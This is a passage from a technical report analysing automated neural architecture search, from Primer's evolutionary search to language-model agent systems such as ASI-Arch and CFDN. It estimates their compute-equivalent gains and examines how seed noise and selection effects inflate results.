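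2. It copies the parent and makes one random change. For example, it may delete an instruction, insert a new one, swap two of them or change a constant. If the new program does exactly the same calculation as the old one, it makes another change.
3. It trains the new design for about 14 minutes. Designs in the better half continue, and the program halves the field again after 41 minutes, 95 minutes and 3.4 hours. About one in sixteen reaches the limit of seven hours.
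4. It adds the new design to the population and removes the oldest member, so a design can't stay in the population forever because of one lucky score.

An insertion of this kind can turn ReLU into squared ReLU, since a single "square" instruction after "take the maximum with zero" is enough.

The average trial took 68 minutes and about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The researchers retrained the best 100 designs and chose the winner from those. The search used 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, about 7 percent of the compute the team later used to train a single 1.9-billion-parameter model.

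The search depended on the human design it started from. A search that started from random programs made little progress, because 78 percent of random programs the same length as the transformer's broke down within five minutes of training.

### What Primer found

The two most useful changes in the winning design were squared ReLU and a short convolution after the query, key and value projections. The convolution mixes each token's vector with those of the two tokens before it. For the key of token t, it computes

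k′ₜ = w₀ ⊗ kₜ + w₁ ⊗ kₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊗ kₜ₋₂

where w₀, w₁ and w₂ are learned vectors. In the phrase "New York", the key for "York" can thus carry the information that "New" came just before it. A layer of width 2,048 gains fewer than 20,000 weights from this change, compared with 50 million in the whole layer.

Researchers had to separate these two changes, the squared ReLU and the convolution, from the rest of the winning program. The program also multiplied some vectors by −1.12, which made no difference, and derived the queries from the keys, which usually made results worse. Another change helped only with texts of a fixed length, so the researchers dropped it. They recommended a simpler version with only the squared ReLU and the convolution, which did about as well as the full design.

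In tests by So and colleagues, Primer matched the final quality of an original transformer with 537 million parameters using 4.2 times less compute. They also tested a transformer improved with SwiGLU and RMS normalization, both of which people had already found. The table shows how much less compute each design needed to reach that quality.

| Model size | Improved transformer | Primer | Primer's gain over the improved transformer |
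|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 1.3× | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 110 million | 1.6× | 1.9× | 1.2× |
| 537 million | 3.4× | 4.2× | 1.2× |

Most of the 4.2-fold gain was therefore available without a search. In the largest comparison, Primer's advantage grows to a factor of 2.0 if the target is the improved transformer's own final quality. A model of fixed size learns more and more slowly near the end of training, so a small lead in quality then corresponds to a large difference in compute. Researchers could exaggerate a gain by training the baseline for longer than necessary, as So and colleagues point out.

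When the team chose the best model size for each compute budget, Primer's loss fell with compute at about the same rate as the transformer's. Its compute-equivalent gain was therefore roughly constant in models with 23 to 385 million parameters, so Primer is not a scale-dependent change. At Epoch AI's central guess of tenfold progress a year, a gain of 1.2 times equals about four weeks of progress, and a gain of 2.0 times equals less than four months.

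The gain carried over to practical tests. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched a GELU transformer using a third of the compute. With equal compute, it did significantly better on 15 of 27 tasks and worse on two. But when encoder-decoder models with the same changes were trained to fill in missing text, they did only about as well as the improved transformer.

### Random search as a competitor

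A search method is worth its complexity only if it finds better designs than random choice does with the same compute. Zoph and Le's controller beat random search in their own control experiment. But several later teams barely tested their methods against random choice. Li and Talwalkar note that one team compared its method with a single random design, and another with eight.

Li and Talwalkar ran a stronger test with DARTS, a leading gradient-based method. DARTS had found a recurrent cell with a perplexity of 55.7 on the Penn Treebank. Random search in the same space, with all candidates sharing weights, found one with 55.5. A repeat with different seeds found a worse one, at 56.5, so the two methods are close, but the result doesn't show that random search is better. Random search with early stopping tried over 300 designs in two days on one chip and reached 56.4. ENAS, another leading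 method, had reported 56.3, but Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce that figure.

*A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that random search produced better recurrent cells than any other method Yu, Sciuto and colleagues tested.

Random search does well in these spaces partly because people had already filled them with good designs. If nearly every candidate works, a smarter search method can't improve much on random choice. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested larger and harder spaces for image recognition and found cases where efficient search did substantially better than random search. In the Primer space, where most random programs fail, a random search would waste most of its trials.

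A space full of good designs also limits how much any search can gain. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) examined a public collection of image networks with known results. The best of 2,000 randomly chosen networks had an average test accuracy of 93.66 percent, and the best network in the whole collection scored 94.18 percent, so even a perfect search would have gained only about half a point over random sampling.

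### What later models kept

Squared ReLU has lasted longest. It held up against SwiGLU in the later test by Zhao and colleagues, and Nvidia used it in its Nemotron-4 models. Short convolutions on queries, keys and values also appear in some recent linear-attention models, including Kimi Linear, but their designers may have taken the idea from elsewhere, since So and colleagues cite earlier transformers with similar convolutions.

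Neither Zoph and Le's cell nor the Evolved Transformer became a standard part of large language models. SwiGLU, which Shazeer found by hand, is far more common than anything these searches produced.

### What the best of N trials is worth

Suppose the scores of random designs follow a normal distribution. If F(x) is the chance that one design scores below x, the chance that all N designs score below x is F(x)^N. For 1,000 designs, this chance is one half when x is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best design's average score should also be about that high.

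Very good designs could also be more common than a normal distribution implies. In a simple heavy-tailed distribution, the chance that a design scores above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1, so designs twice as good are eight times rarer. The table gives the expected score of the best design under both distributions, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Number of trials | Normal distribution | Heavy-tailed example |
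|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 32 |

With normally distributed scores, going from 1,000 to 10,000 trials adds only about 0.6 standard deviations to the best design's lead over the average. In the heavy-tailed case, the same increase more than doubles that lead, and a large enough search could find a sudden capability gain. The results of a small search won't distinguish the two cases, because the best of ten designs scores almost the same in both.

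The candidates' average quality matters too, since most random changes make a working design worse. If the average candidate is two standard deviations below the current design, the best of 1,000 normally distributed candidates is only about 1.2 standard deviations above it.

Evolution can do better than testing the same number of designs in one round because each round builds on earlier winners. If gains added up fully, ten rounds that each kept the best of 100 designs would yield an improvement of 25 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000 designs in a single round. But good changes become harder to find as a design improves, and their effects overlap, so real searches gain much less.

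In the controlled comparisons of layer changes, the largest losses were much larger than the largest gains. Zhao and colleagues tested changes that ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 16. None of the roughly 70 variants in the two large comparisons came close to a tenfold compute-equivalent gain. Even if these variants were independent random samples, changes that good could still make up as much as 4 percent of all candidates (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence).

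Primer's 25,000 trials are stronger evidence against frequent large jumps. If the trials had been independent, finding no tenfold gain would suggest that such gains occur in fewer than about one in 8,000 trials. But the candidates were closely related and were tested only in very small models. The transformer shows that much larger gains exist outside such a narrow search space, but people found it by replacing the recurrent network instead of adjusting its cell.

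### Luck among the finalists

Suppose a search trains 1,000 models that differ only in their seed. With the seed noise of 0.21 points in Zhao and colleagues' baseline, the best model would appear 3.24 × 0.21 ≈ 0.7 points better than average, even though none of the models has a better design. That difference is about as large as the second-best gain among the 19 changes in their comparison.

If the designs do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let τ be the standard deviation of the designs' true quality and σ the seed noise. When both are normally distributed, the real share of the lead is on average

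τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the designs' true scores have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.1 points and the measurement noise has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.21, the best of 1,000 designs appears 0.75 points better than average, but only 0.14 points of that are real. If τ is 0.42 with the same σ, the best design appears 1.5 points better, and 1.2 of those are real. A noisy search is therefore least reliable for finding small improvements, which are the most common kind.

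Researchers can remove this error by retraining the finalists with new seeds and ignoring the original scores. If they train ten finalists five times each, the noise in each average falls to 0.09 points. But if all ten are equally good, the best will still look about 0.14 points better than it is. The researchers have to test the winner again after choosing it to get an unbiased estimate of its quality.

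Primer passed a test of this kind. The ordinary transformer's perplexity on the search task had a spread of about 0.30. If that figure is the standard deviation between runs, the best of 25,000 identical copies would have scored about 1.2 better than average by luck. Primer's lead in the full-length comparison was 1.7, and it also did better in other codebases and on other chips, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

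Stopping trials early adds a different error, because designs learn at different speeds. Li and Talwalkar retrained four finalists from different searches. After 300 passes through the training text, the DARTS cell was last of the four, but after 3,600 passes it was second. Repeating the 300-pass runs with more random seeds would not have corrected this ranking if the cell learns more slowly at first.

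### Jumps that depend on the seed

Chance can affect individual abilities much more than it affects a benchmark average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition and tested on longer problems. At many model sizes, models that differed only in their random seeds fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did poorly. Someone who trains one model at each size could see a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

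*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked for the cause of sudden capability gains in Pythia, a public family of language models. The researchers studied five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns those abilities require. Earlier work they cite found that larger models are more likely to succeed.

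Repeated runs could therefore produce a rare success. If an ability appears in 1 percent of runs, 100 runs have a 63 percent chance of producing it at least once, and 300 runs have a 95 percent chance. But since larger models acquire such abilities more reliably, a lucky seed probably gives a small model an ability that a larger one would have learned anyway. The evidence also concerns particular tasks, not a jump in general capability. A developer could instead use the compute for 100 runs on a single run 100 times as large, which would lower the loss by about 21 percent on the curve by Kaplan and colleagues.

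When an ability appears in only some training runs, a search is more likely to select a design that merely had a lucky seed. Suppose the ability appears in 20 percent of runs with either of two designs. If researchers train each design once, there is a 16 percent chance that the new design has the ability and the old one lacks it, which would look like a breakthrough on that task. A design that raised the chance of success from 20 to 90 percent would be valuable, but showing the improvement takes several runs of each design.

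### What a small trial can reveal

Training a model with 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 20 million × 1 billion = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. ASI-Arch, a later search run by language-model agents, used trials of this size, and Primer's average trial was slightly smaller. A thousand such trials use about 1/5,000 of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

Small trials can detect some very important changes. The transformer's gain over the LSTM, for example, was already large at this scale, so small trials would have favored the transformer in any search space that included both.

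A change whose value grows more slowly could easily escape notice. Suppose its compute-equivalent gain is 1 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and grows as C^0.1. The change would look useless in the trial at 10¹⁷ FLOP and harmful in one with a hundredth of the compute, but at 10²⁵ FLOP its gain would be 6.3. A search could detect the trend by testing designs at both 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP. The gain would rise from 0.63 to 1, which corresponds to a difference in loss of about 2.3 percent on the Kaplan curve, or about nine times the seed noise in Shazeer's short runs. But researchers would still have to assume that the trend continues over another eight orders of magnitude.

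Other changes have no measurable effect in a small trial. The Primer search used texts of at most 64 tokens, so it could not have found that gated attention helps when developers extend a model's context to 128,000 tokens. Similarly, reinforcement learning for reasoning works only if the model already solves the problem sometimes, and a model with 20 million parameters rarely solves hard problems.

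Small trials also favor changes whose benefits shrink in larger models. Primer's winning design had a feed-forward network twelve times as wide as the rest of the layer, instead of four times. The extra width helped a great deal at 35 million parameters but much less in larger models, and So and colleagues therefore left it out of their recommended design. Rankings can also change between larger sizes, as they did between 1.2 and 3 billion parameters in Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

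The obvious remedy is to test the finalists in larger models, but these tests soon take more compute than the search. To compare Primer with an ordinary transformer at 1.9 billion parameters, So and colleagues used roughly 28 times the compute of the entire search. Developers can run such tests on only a few finalists, so a change that helps only in large models won't be tested in one unless it already ranks near the top in small trials.

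## Architecture search run by language-model agents

The program that found Primer changed code at random. A language model can read the code before changing it, look up published research and take earlier results into account. Since 2025 several teams have used language models to design new layers. Their searches need far fewer trials than Primer's 25,000, but the gains they have found are no larger than Primer's.

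### Writing code instead of choosing from a list

Older searches combined a fixed set of building blocks, but a language model writes ordinary code, so it can propose any layer a person could program.

Researchers still restrict what the model may write. The best-known system of this kind is ASI-Arch, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and its partners, described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The model can rewrite one layer but must keep the layer's width, inputs and outputs. It also may not use any design whose compute grows with the square of the text's length. This limits the search to linear attention and similar designs. It excludes standard attention, so a search with the same rule could not have found the transformer.

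ASI-Arch starts from DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that people designed. Ordinary linear attention adds each new key and value to a matrix of fixed size. DeltaNet first reads what the matrix already returns for the key, then writes only a correction:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

where βₜ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the matrix returns 5 for a key of length one, and the new value is 7. Ordinary linear attention adds 7, so the matrix then returns 12. DeltaNet at full strength adds only the difference of 2, so the matrix returns 7.

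### One round of ASI-Arch

Each round has four steps:

1. A "Researcher" agent receives one of the ten best designs so far, four other good designs for comparison, and three notes from a collection of about 150 that summarizes some 100 papers. It writes the code for a new layer and explains the idea behind it.
2. Other language models compare the explanation with the five most similar earlier ones and reject near-copies. They also look for errors in the code, such as letting a token use later tokens.
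3. An "Engineer" agent trains a model with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging agent tries to repair it. A monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as DeltaNet.
4. An "Analyzer" agent compares the result with those of closely related designs and writes down what probably helped or hurt. Later rounds can use this analysis.

The checks matter because much of the generated code does not work. In a test by Xu and colleagues, ASI-Arch and a general-purpose search program called OpenEvolve each made 120 attempts using the same language model. ASI-Arch got valid results from 37 percent of its attempts, compared with 8 percent for OpenEvolve. ASI-Arch's lowest loss was 6.4 percent below DeltaNet's, while OpenEvolve's was 0.9 percent below DeltaNet's.

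### A score that discards very large gains

ASI-Arch ranks designs by the formula

Fitness = (σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement in benchmarks) + J) / 3

where σ squeezes any improvement into the range from 0 to 1. J is a language model's rating of the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance, also converted to that range. On the rating scale, DeltaNet gets 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement by people, gets 10. After conversion these become 0.44 and 1.

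If σ is the standard sigmoid, a design with no improvement gets 0.5, so even a large drop in loss can add at most another 0.5 to the sum. A better rating can add 0.56. As the search found better designs, the first two terms leveled off and the rating had more influence. The researchers intended this, to encourage variety, but it makes the later rankings depend more on a language model's subjective rating.

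The search also discards any design whose training loss is more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's. Such a result usually comes from a bug that lets the model see the tokens it is supposed to predict. But the search would also discard a real breakthrough of that size, which would be equivalent to about eight times the compute on the curve by Kaplan and colleagues. Researchers can test for such leaks directly by changing later tokens and checking that the model's predictions at earlier positions stay the same, but ASI-Arch runs this test only on designs that reach the next stage.

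### From 1,773 trials to five finalists

The search ran 1,773 trials, which took about half of the project's 20,000 GPU hours. In 1,350 of them, or 76 percent, the new design beat DeltaNet on both the measured scores and the rating, so this test was easy to pass. The researchers then trained about 150 designs at 340 million parameters. At that size, 105 beat both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, and these are the paper's "105 state-of-the-art architectures". Many of these designs are closely related. Most have "gate", "fusion" or "router" in their names, and some share a name.

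The gains were smaller in larger models. HybridGateFlow, the design with the lowest loss at 340 million parameters, beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.4 percent at 20 million parameters and 2.2 percent at 340 million. On the Kaplan curve, its compute-equivalent gain fell from about 2.5 to 1.6. One possible reason is that the new designs add weights, which help a tiny model more than a larger one.

Five designs went on to a final test at 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows their gains over DeltaNet in percentage points. The search had used the eight development benchmarks to choose designs, while the other six were new.

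| Design | Development benchmarks | New benchmarks | All fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |
| HierGateNet | +0.83 | +0.66 | +0.75 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +0.68 | +0.45 | +0.57 |
| PathGateFusionNet | +0.86 | −0.11 | +0.44 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | −0.02 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| Mamba2 (designed by people) | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Gated DeltaNet (designed by people) | −0.67 | −0.46 | −0.58 |

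Xu and colleagues emphasize that the best design's gain of 0.97 points is nearly three times Mamba2's 0.34, but they report only one score per model and no seed noise. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, seed noise on a similar average was 0.21 points, so two equally good models would typically differ by about 0.3. If the noise is similar here, Mamba2's gain could easily be chance, and the ratio between the two gains is too uncertain to mean much.

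The new benchmarks are the fairer test because the designs were chosen by their scores on the development benchmarks, which exaggerates the winners' quality. The five finalists gained an average of 0.29 points on the new benchmarks, compared with 0.77 on the development benchmarks. A gain of 0.29 could come from an unlucky DeltaNet run.

Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet overall, but 0.47 points of that gap came from a single test, a set of yes-or-no questions on which it scored 6.6 points lower.

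### Better loss, slower training

The perplexity evidence is stronger for FusionGatedFIRNet. It keeps DeltaNet's memory but adds separate paths for nearby text. Each path has its own sigmoid gate, so several can be fully open at once. On Wikipedia text, it lowered perplexity from 17.00 to 15.77, a 2.7 percent reduction in loss. On the Kaplan curve, that is equivalent to about 1.7 times the training compute, while Mamba2's perplexity of 16.66 is equivalent to 1.15 times.

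Part of that advantage disappears when training time is taken into account. Every model in the comparison trained on the same number of tokens, but the finalists process 18 to 32 percent fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet. Adjusting for this reduces a gain of 1.7 to between 1.2 and 1.4. The finalists also use 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory during the test, compared with 11 for DeltaNet, and process prompts little more than half as fast. The search that produced the Evolved Transformer had the same weakness.

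Better low-level code might recover some of this speed. In *ASI-Evolve*, the paper on the group's follow-up system, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) note that the search designs the attention mechanism but doesn't write optimized code for the chip. They don't guarantee that optimization would close the gap.

### Where the ideas came from

A language model sorted the ideas in all 1,773 designs by origin. It traced 52 percent to the collection of human papers, 38 percent to the system's earlier experiments, and 10 percent to neither. Among the 105 selected designs, the share from earlier experiments rose to 45 percent and the share of original ideas fell to 7 percent.

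These percentages are only as reliable as the language model's judgment, but the selected designs fit the pattern. They rely mainly on gates and convolutions, which people had used in such layers for years. The search combined known parts in new ways and used its own results to identify which combinations worked.

The combinations also helped in related architectures, mostly in the weakest one. Xu and colleagues had the system summarize its findings as design rules and apply them to three other linear-time models at 340 million parameters. Mamba2 gained 0.35 points and HGRN2 gained 0.14. GLA gained 2.05, but it started more than two points behind the others and ended level with them. The rules seem to have given GLA something the other two already had.

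### A steady count of discoveries

The number of designs above the threshold grew almost linearly throughout the search. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that more compute reliably produces more discoveries.

The threshold for counting a design stayed the same throughout the search, and about 6 percent of the trials led to one of the 105 designs that passed it. If every trial had the same 6 percent chance of passing, the count would grow in proportion to the number of trials even if the search did not improve with experience. Ten times as many trials would produce about ten times as many passing designs, but if scores were normally distributed, the best design would be only slightly better.

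The same group later repeated the search with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping after 120 results. The best score rose unevenly. Scores are given before division by three, so the maximum is 3. In one run, the best score stayed at 2.35 between 20 and 100 results, then reached 2.52 by 120. In another, GPT-5.5, rather than people, had compiled the notes on the literature, and the best score reached 2.55 after 80 results and stayed there. So an AI system can compile these notes about as well as people did, although people had written the papers they cover.

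### Larger gains from data

ASI-Evolve uses a similar loop for other parts of AI development. Its architecture results are those of ASI-Arch. (The two papers disagree about the final training runs, which used 15 billion tokens in one account and 100 billion in the other. The published batch size and number of steps multiply to about 15.7 billion.)

In the second task, agents wrote rules for cleaning academic web text, for example by removing duplicates and leftover page code. Xu and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of the original or cleaned text. Training on the cleaned text raised the average score over 18 benchmarks from 40.2 to 44.1 percent, a gain about four times as large as the best one from architecture. The score on a broad knowledge test rose from 27.5 to 46.1 percent.

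Nearly 90 percent of the total gain came from four multiple-choice tests on which the first model had scored little better than random guessing. Most of the other 14 scores changed by less than two points, and some fell. The cleaned text may have made the model just capable enough to handle the questions on those four tests, which would make the jump a threshold effect. Still, changing the training text, without adding a new layer, produced the largest jump in any of these agent searches.

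The third task was to design a new rule for how rewards change the model's weights in reinforcement learning. After 300 rounds, the best rule raised the score on one set of competition problems from 67.5 to 80 percent. All scores on that set are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that it has 40 questions and that the gain is five more correct answers. On a collection of olympiad problems, the same rule raised the score from 45.9 to 51.0.

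Some reports exaggerated these results. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes ASI-Evolve as "nearly three times faster at improving itself", based on the gains of 0.97 and 0.34 points. Those gains are differences in benchmark scores and do not measure speed. The search improved small test models but did not change the language models that ran it. In the same article, Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, says people always supply the initial purpose and core ideas.

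### Sixteen researchers with different backgrounds

A more recent search used a much stronger language model and far fewer trials. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, set up a team of sixteen agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra. The researchers suspected that copies of one model would keep producing the same ideas, so they gave each agent a document of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as cache design, Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems.

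The agents share all results, but each also keeps private notes. In each of 80 iterations, one agent proposes a design, two reviewers check it, and another agent writes the code. After the first sixteen turns, the system chooses the next agent by the score

r̄ + 0.25 · √(ln N_total / N)

where r̄ is the agent's average reward, N is its number of past turns and N_total is the number for the whole team, with recent turns counting more. An agent earns a reward only if its design beats the best one known when its turn began. Suppose the team's total is 30. An agent with four turns and an average reward of 0.1 scores 0.33, while one with a single unsuccessful turn scores 0.46, so the less-tested agent goes next.

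The search used its budget to train 63 designs, each with about 150 million parameters. Each trial used about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 130 times as much as a trial in ASI-Arch. The comparison was also fairer than ASI-Arch's because every design had the same total compute, so designs that needed more compute per token were trained on fewer tokens. In addition, no design could take more than 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline.

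### Context-First DeltaNet

The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), the latest in a series of human refinements of DeltaNet. GDN2 stores everything in a matrix, and what it returns depends on the query. The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a second memory, a vector m that contributes the same information to every query, like the constant term in a regression.

At each token, the two memories together predict the token's value. The prediction error then updates the vector first and the matrix second:

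m ← m + (c/κ) · error

S ← S + (1/κ) · a · (remaining error)ᵀ

remaining error = (1 − c²β/κ) · error

Here a is an address computed from the token's key, c is a small learned weight, β is the average strength of the erase gate, and κ is a correction that stays close to one. Before the update, the matrix decays as it does in GDN2.

Updating the vector first has little effect. At the start of training, c² is 1/128, so the matrix receives more than 99 percent of the original error. The formulas limit the learned numbers so that the vector can never take more than about 16 percent of that error.

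Several agents contributed to the design. An agent with a background in linear attention added the vector, drawing on a paper that had put a similar constant term into attention. Others changed how the matrix computes its addresses and rescaled the corrections. The next version updated the matrix first, which improved perplexity but made the model worse at reasoning and retrieval. In response, an agent with a background in predictive representations reversed the order, producing CFDN at iteration 68. Random mutation could also have reversed the order, but only by chance.

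### A retrieval gain that mostly disappeared

During the search, CFDN's largest improvement over GDN2 was in retrieval, where a model has to find a fact hidden in a long text. CFDN scored 50.0 percent, compared with 28.9 percent for GDN2. In the full evaluation of the same models, the gain was only 4.0 points, from 25.8 to 29.8 percent.

The search had used an easier test, which gave the model the first token of the answer and had it predict each later token from the correct preceding ones. In the full test, the model had to write the whole answer itself. On the simplest task with texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN scored 98 percent on the easier test and 1 percent on the full one, while GDN2 scored 25 and 19 percent. The search had therefore selected a design that, at least on this task, was very good at continuing an answer but much worse at starting one.

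At 1.3 billion parameters, the retrieval gain shrank to 0.4 points (from 66.9 to 67.3 percent). CFDN beat GDN2 in six of the fourteen combinations of task and text length, lost in six, and tied in two. Some differences were large. At 4,000 tokens, CFDN scored 32 points higher than GDN2 on one task and 15 points lower on another.

Liu and colleagues also ran a search that optimized only next-token prediction. Its best design had much lower perplexity than CFDN on one of the two text collections (46.4 compared with 52.3), but higher perplexity on the other and lower scores on reasoning and retrieval. Any search is likely to have this problem because it can optimize only what it measures.

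### Did the team structure help?

Liu and colleagues tested the team's organization by repeating the search with one feature removed at a time. They compared designs by utility, which is calculated by putting the improvements over GDN2 in prediction, reasoning and retrieval on a common scale and averaging them.

| Version of the team | Trained designs | Best utility | Designs better than their parent |
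|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 63 | 1.04 | 9 of 41 |
| No disciplinary backgrounds | 67 | 0.54 | 12 of 42 |
| No private memory | 65 | 0.56 | 5 of 32 |
| Fixed order of turns | 68 | 0.76 | 15 of 46 |

The backgrounds nearly doubled the best utility. Without them, the team found its best design at iteration 22. But each version ran only once, and the best of about 65 designs depends heavily on luck. The full team also improved on a parent design in only 22 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent without backgrounds and 33 percent with a fixed order of turns (last column). Its lead in utility also includes CFDN's large gain on the easier retrieval test. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that varied backgrounds help, and a few repeated runs of each version would resolve much of the uncertainty.

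### Human-made and search-made steps

CFDN continues a series developed over years. Liu and colleagues trained its recent members with equal compute. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) lets the matrix fade over time, at one rate per head. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each channel of the key its own rate. GDN2 adds separate gates for erasing old information and writing new information. The table shows how much each step changed the results at 1.3 billion parameters. Lower perplexity is better, and the other columns are in percentage points.

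| Step | Designed by | Wikipedia perplexity | Reasoning | Synthetic retrieval | Retrieval from real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN to KDA | People | −0.22 | +0.17 | +4.12 | −0.70 |
| KDA to GDN2 | People | 0.00 | −1.25 | +7.75 | +0.05 |
| GDN2 to CFDN | Agents | −0.31 | +1.88 | +0.43 | +0.89 |

The agents' improvement is about as large as the two made by humans. It is the largest of the three on perplexity, reasoning and real-text retrieval, and the smallest on synthetic retrieval. On the Kaplan curve, its perplexity gain is equivalent to using about 1.15 times the compute, compared with 1.10 for the change from GDN to KDA.

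The reasoning gain looks better than it is because GDN2 was unusually weak on those tests. CFDN beats KDA by only 0.63 points. Nearly half of its lead over GDN2 comes from one set of yes-or-no questions, the same kind of test that distorted Gated DeltaNet's score in the ASI-Arch comparison. Each model used only one random seed, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

The three human designs came out in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If agents can repeatedly make an improvement of the same size in 80 iterations, the rate of progress in this line of research will increase. But one successful search is not enough to show that the next will succeed.

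### Tuning and low-level code

Karpathy's autoresearch covers a wider range of changes than ASI-Arch, because the agent can edit training settings as well as layers. In one overnight run that rajveer43 (2026) describes, 126 experiments lowered the loss on held-out text from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or 2.8 percent. Karpathy's two-day run used a 12-layer model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the changes from that run also worked in a 24-layer model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, making training about 1.12 times as fast.

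Some of these changes fixed oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a scaling factor missing from attention and a set of weights without regularization, a common safeguard against overfitting. Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, so the result shows that an agent can find mistakes an expert missed. But later searches can't gain from fixing the same mistakes again.

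### Arranging layers with AIRA

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides architecture search into a coarse task, handled by AIRA-Compose, and a detailed one, handled by AIRA-Design. AIRA-Compose decides how to arrange three kinds of existing parts: attention, feed-forward networks and Mamba layers (bayesiansapien, *AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design*, 2026). This list is fixed, as in the older searches, but a stack of 16 parts still has 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible arrangements.

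Eleven agents had 24 hours to test arrangements of layers in models with a few million parameters. Pepe and colleagues then scaled the best ones up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and obtained 14 architectures. Some combine only attention and feed-forward networks, while others include Mamba layers. At 1 billion parameters and with equal amounts of training text, the best design without Mamba layers was 2.4 percent more accurate than Llama 3.2, Meta's standard transformer, and the best design with them was 3.8 percent more accurate, according to Scripps AI Enablement's summary of the work, *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*.

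The summary also claims that one of the new transformers "scales 54% faster" than Llama 3.2. If this means that the exponent in its scaling law is 54 percent larger, its compute-equivalent gain would grow as C^0.54, whereas the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew only as C^0.33. Tenfold compute would then multiply the new design's gain by 3.5, and a thousandfold increase would multiply it by about 40. This would matter far more than anything else the agents have found. But the larger models span less than a tenfold range in size, and extrapolating the curve greatly magnifies any error in the measured slope. The gain of 2.4 percent at 1 billion parameters doesn't show that such growth will continue.

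AIRA-Design has up to 20 agents write new mechanisms in code, as ASI-Arch does. On two tests of long-text processing, its best designs came within 2.3 and 2.6 percent of the best human results but did not beat them. On Karpathy's autoresearch task, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 reached a loss of 0.968, slightly below the 0.9697 from his overnight run.

### Faster code for the same calculation

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, mostly improves short pieces of code whose quality a program can check quickly. Xu and colleagues credit it with the first improvement in 56 years to Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, progress on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and better scheduling in data centers. It also optimized FlashAttention, a widely used kernel (low-level chip code) for computing attention.

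A faster kernel does the same calculation in less time, so the model learns nothing more from each token. The kernel's share of total training time also limits the benefit. If attention takes 10 percent of that time, even an infinitely fast attention kernel would speed up training by a factor of only 1.11. But such gains are easy to verify, because the new code must produce the same output as the old. They also tend to hold at full scale, which is less certain for gains from a new layer.

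### Fewer trials for a similar gain

The table compares the searches whose published results allow a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. The estimates for ASI-Arch and CFDN use the Kaplan curve.

| Search | Trials | Baseline | Gain of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primer (random changes) | About 25,000 | Transformer with SwiGLU | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | DeltaNet | 1.7, or 1.2 to 1.4 in training time |
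| Autoresearch | About 700 | Karpathy's tuned code | 1.12 in training time |
| CFDN | 63 | GDN2 | 1.15 |

The baselines differ, so the table can't show which method is best. But language models have greatly reduced the number of trials without producing larger gains. Compute has fallen less than the number of trials because some teams now train larger models in each trial. CFDN's 63 trials used about 10²¹ FLOP in total, almost half as much as the entire Primer search. ASI-Arch's small trials used about a tenth as much as Primer's.

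At a pace of tenfold progress a year, CFDN's gain equals about three weeks of progress, and all the gains in the table are well short of a year.

### Repeated searches and adoption

Xu and colleagues ran ASI-Arch twice more to test whether the search would reach similar scores, and the new runs ended at 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3. These runs used only models with 20 million parameters, so they don't confirm the gains at 1.3 billion. AIRA-Design's result on the autoresearch task is more independent because a different team used its own agents. It supports the finding that agents can tune this training code, but it doesn't test Karpathy's 20 changes.

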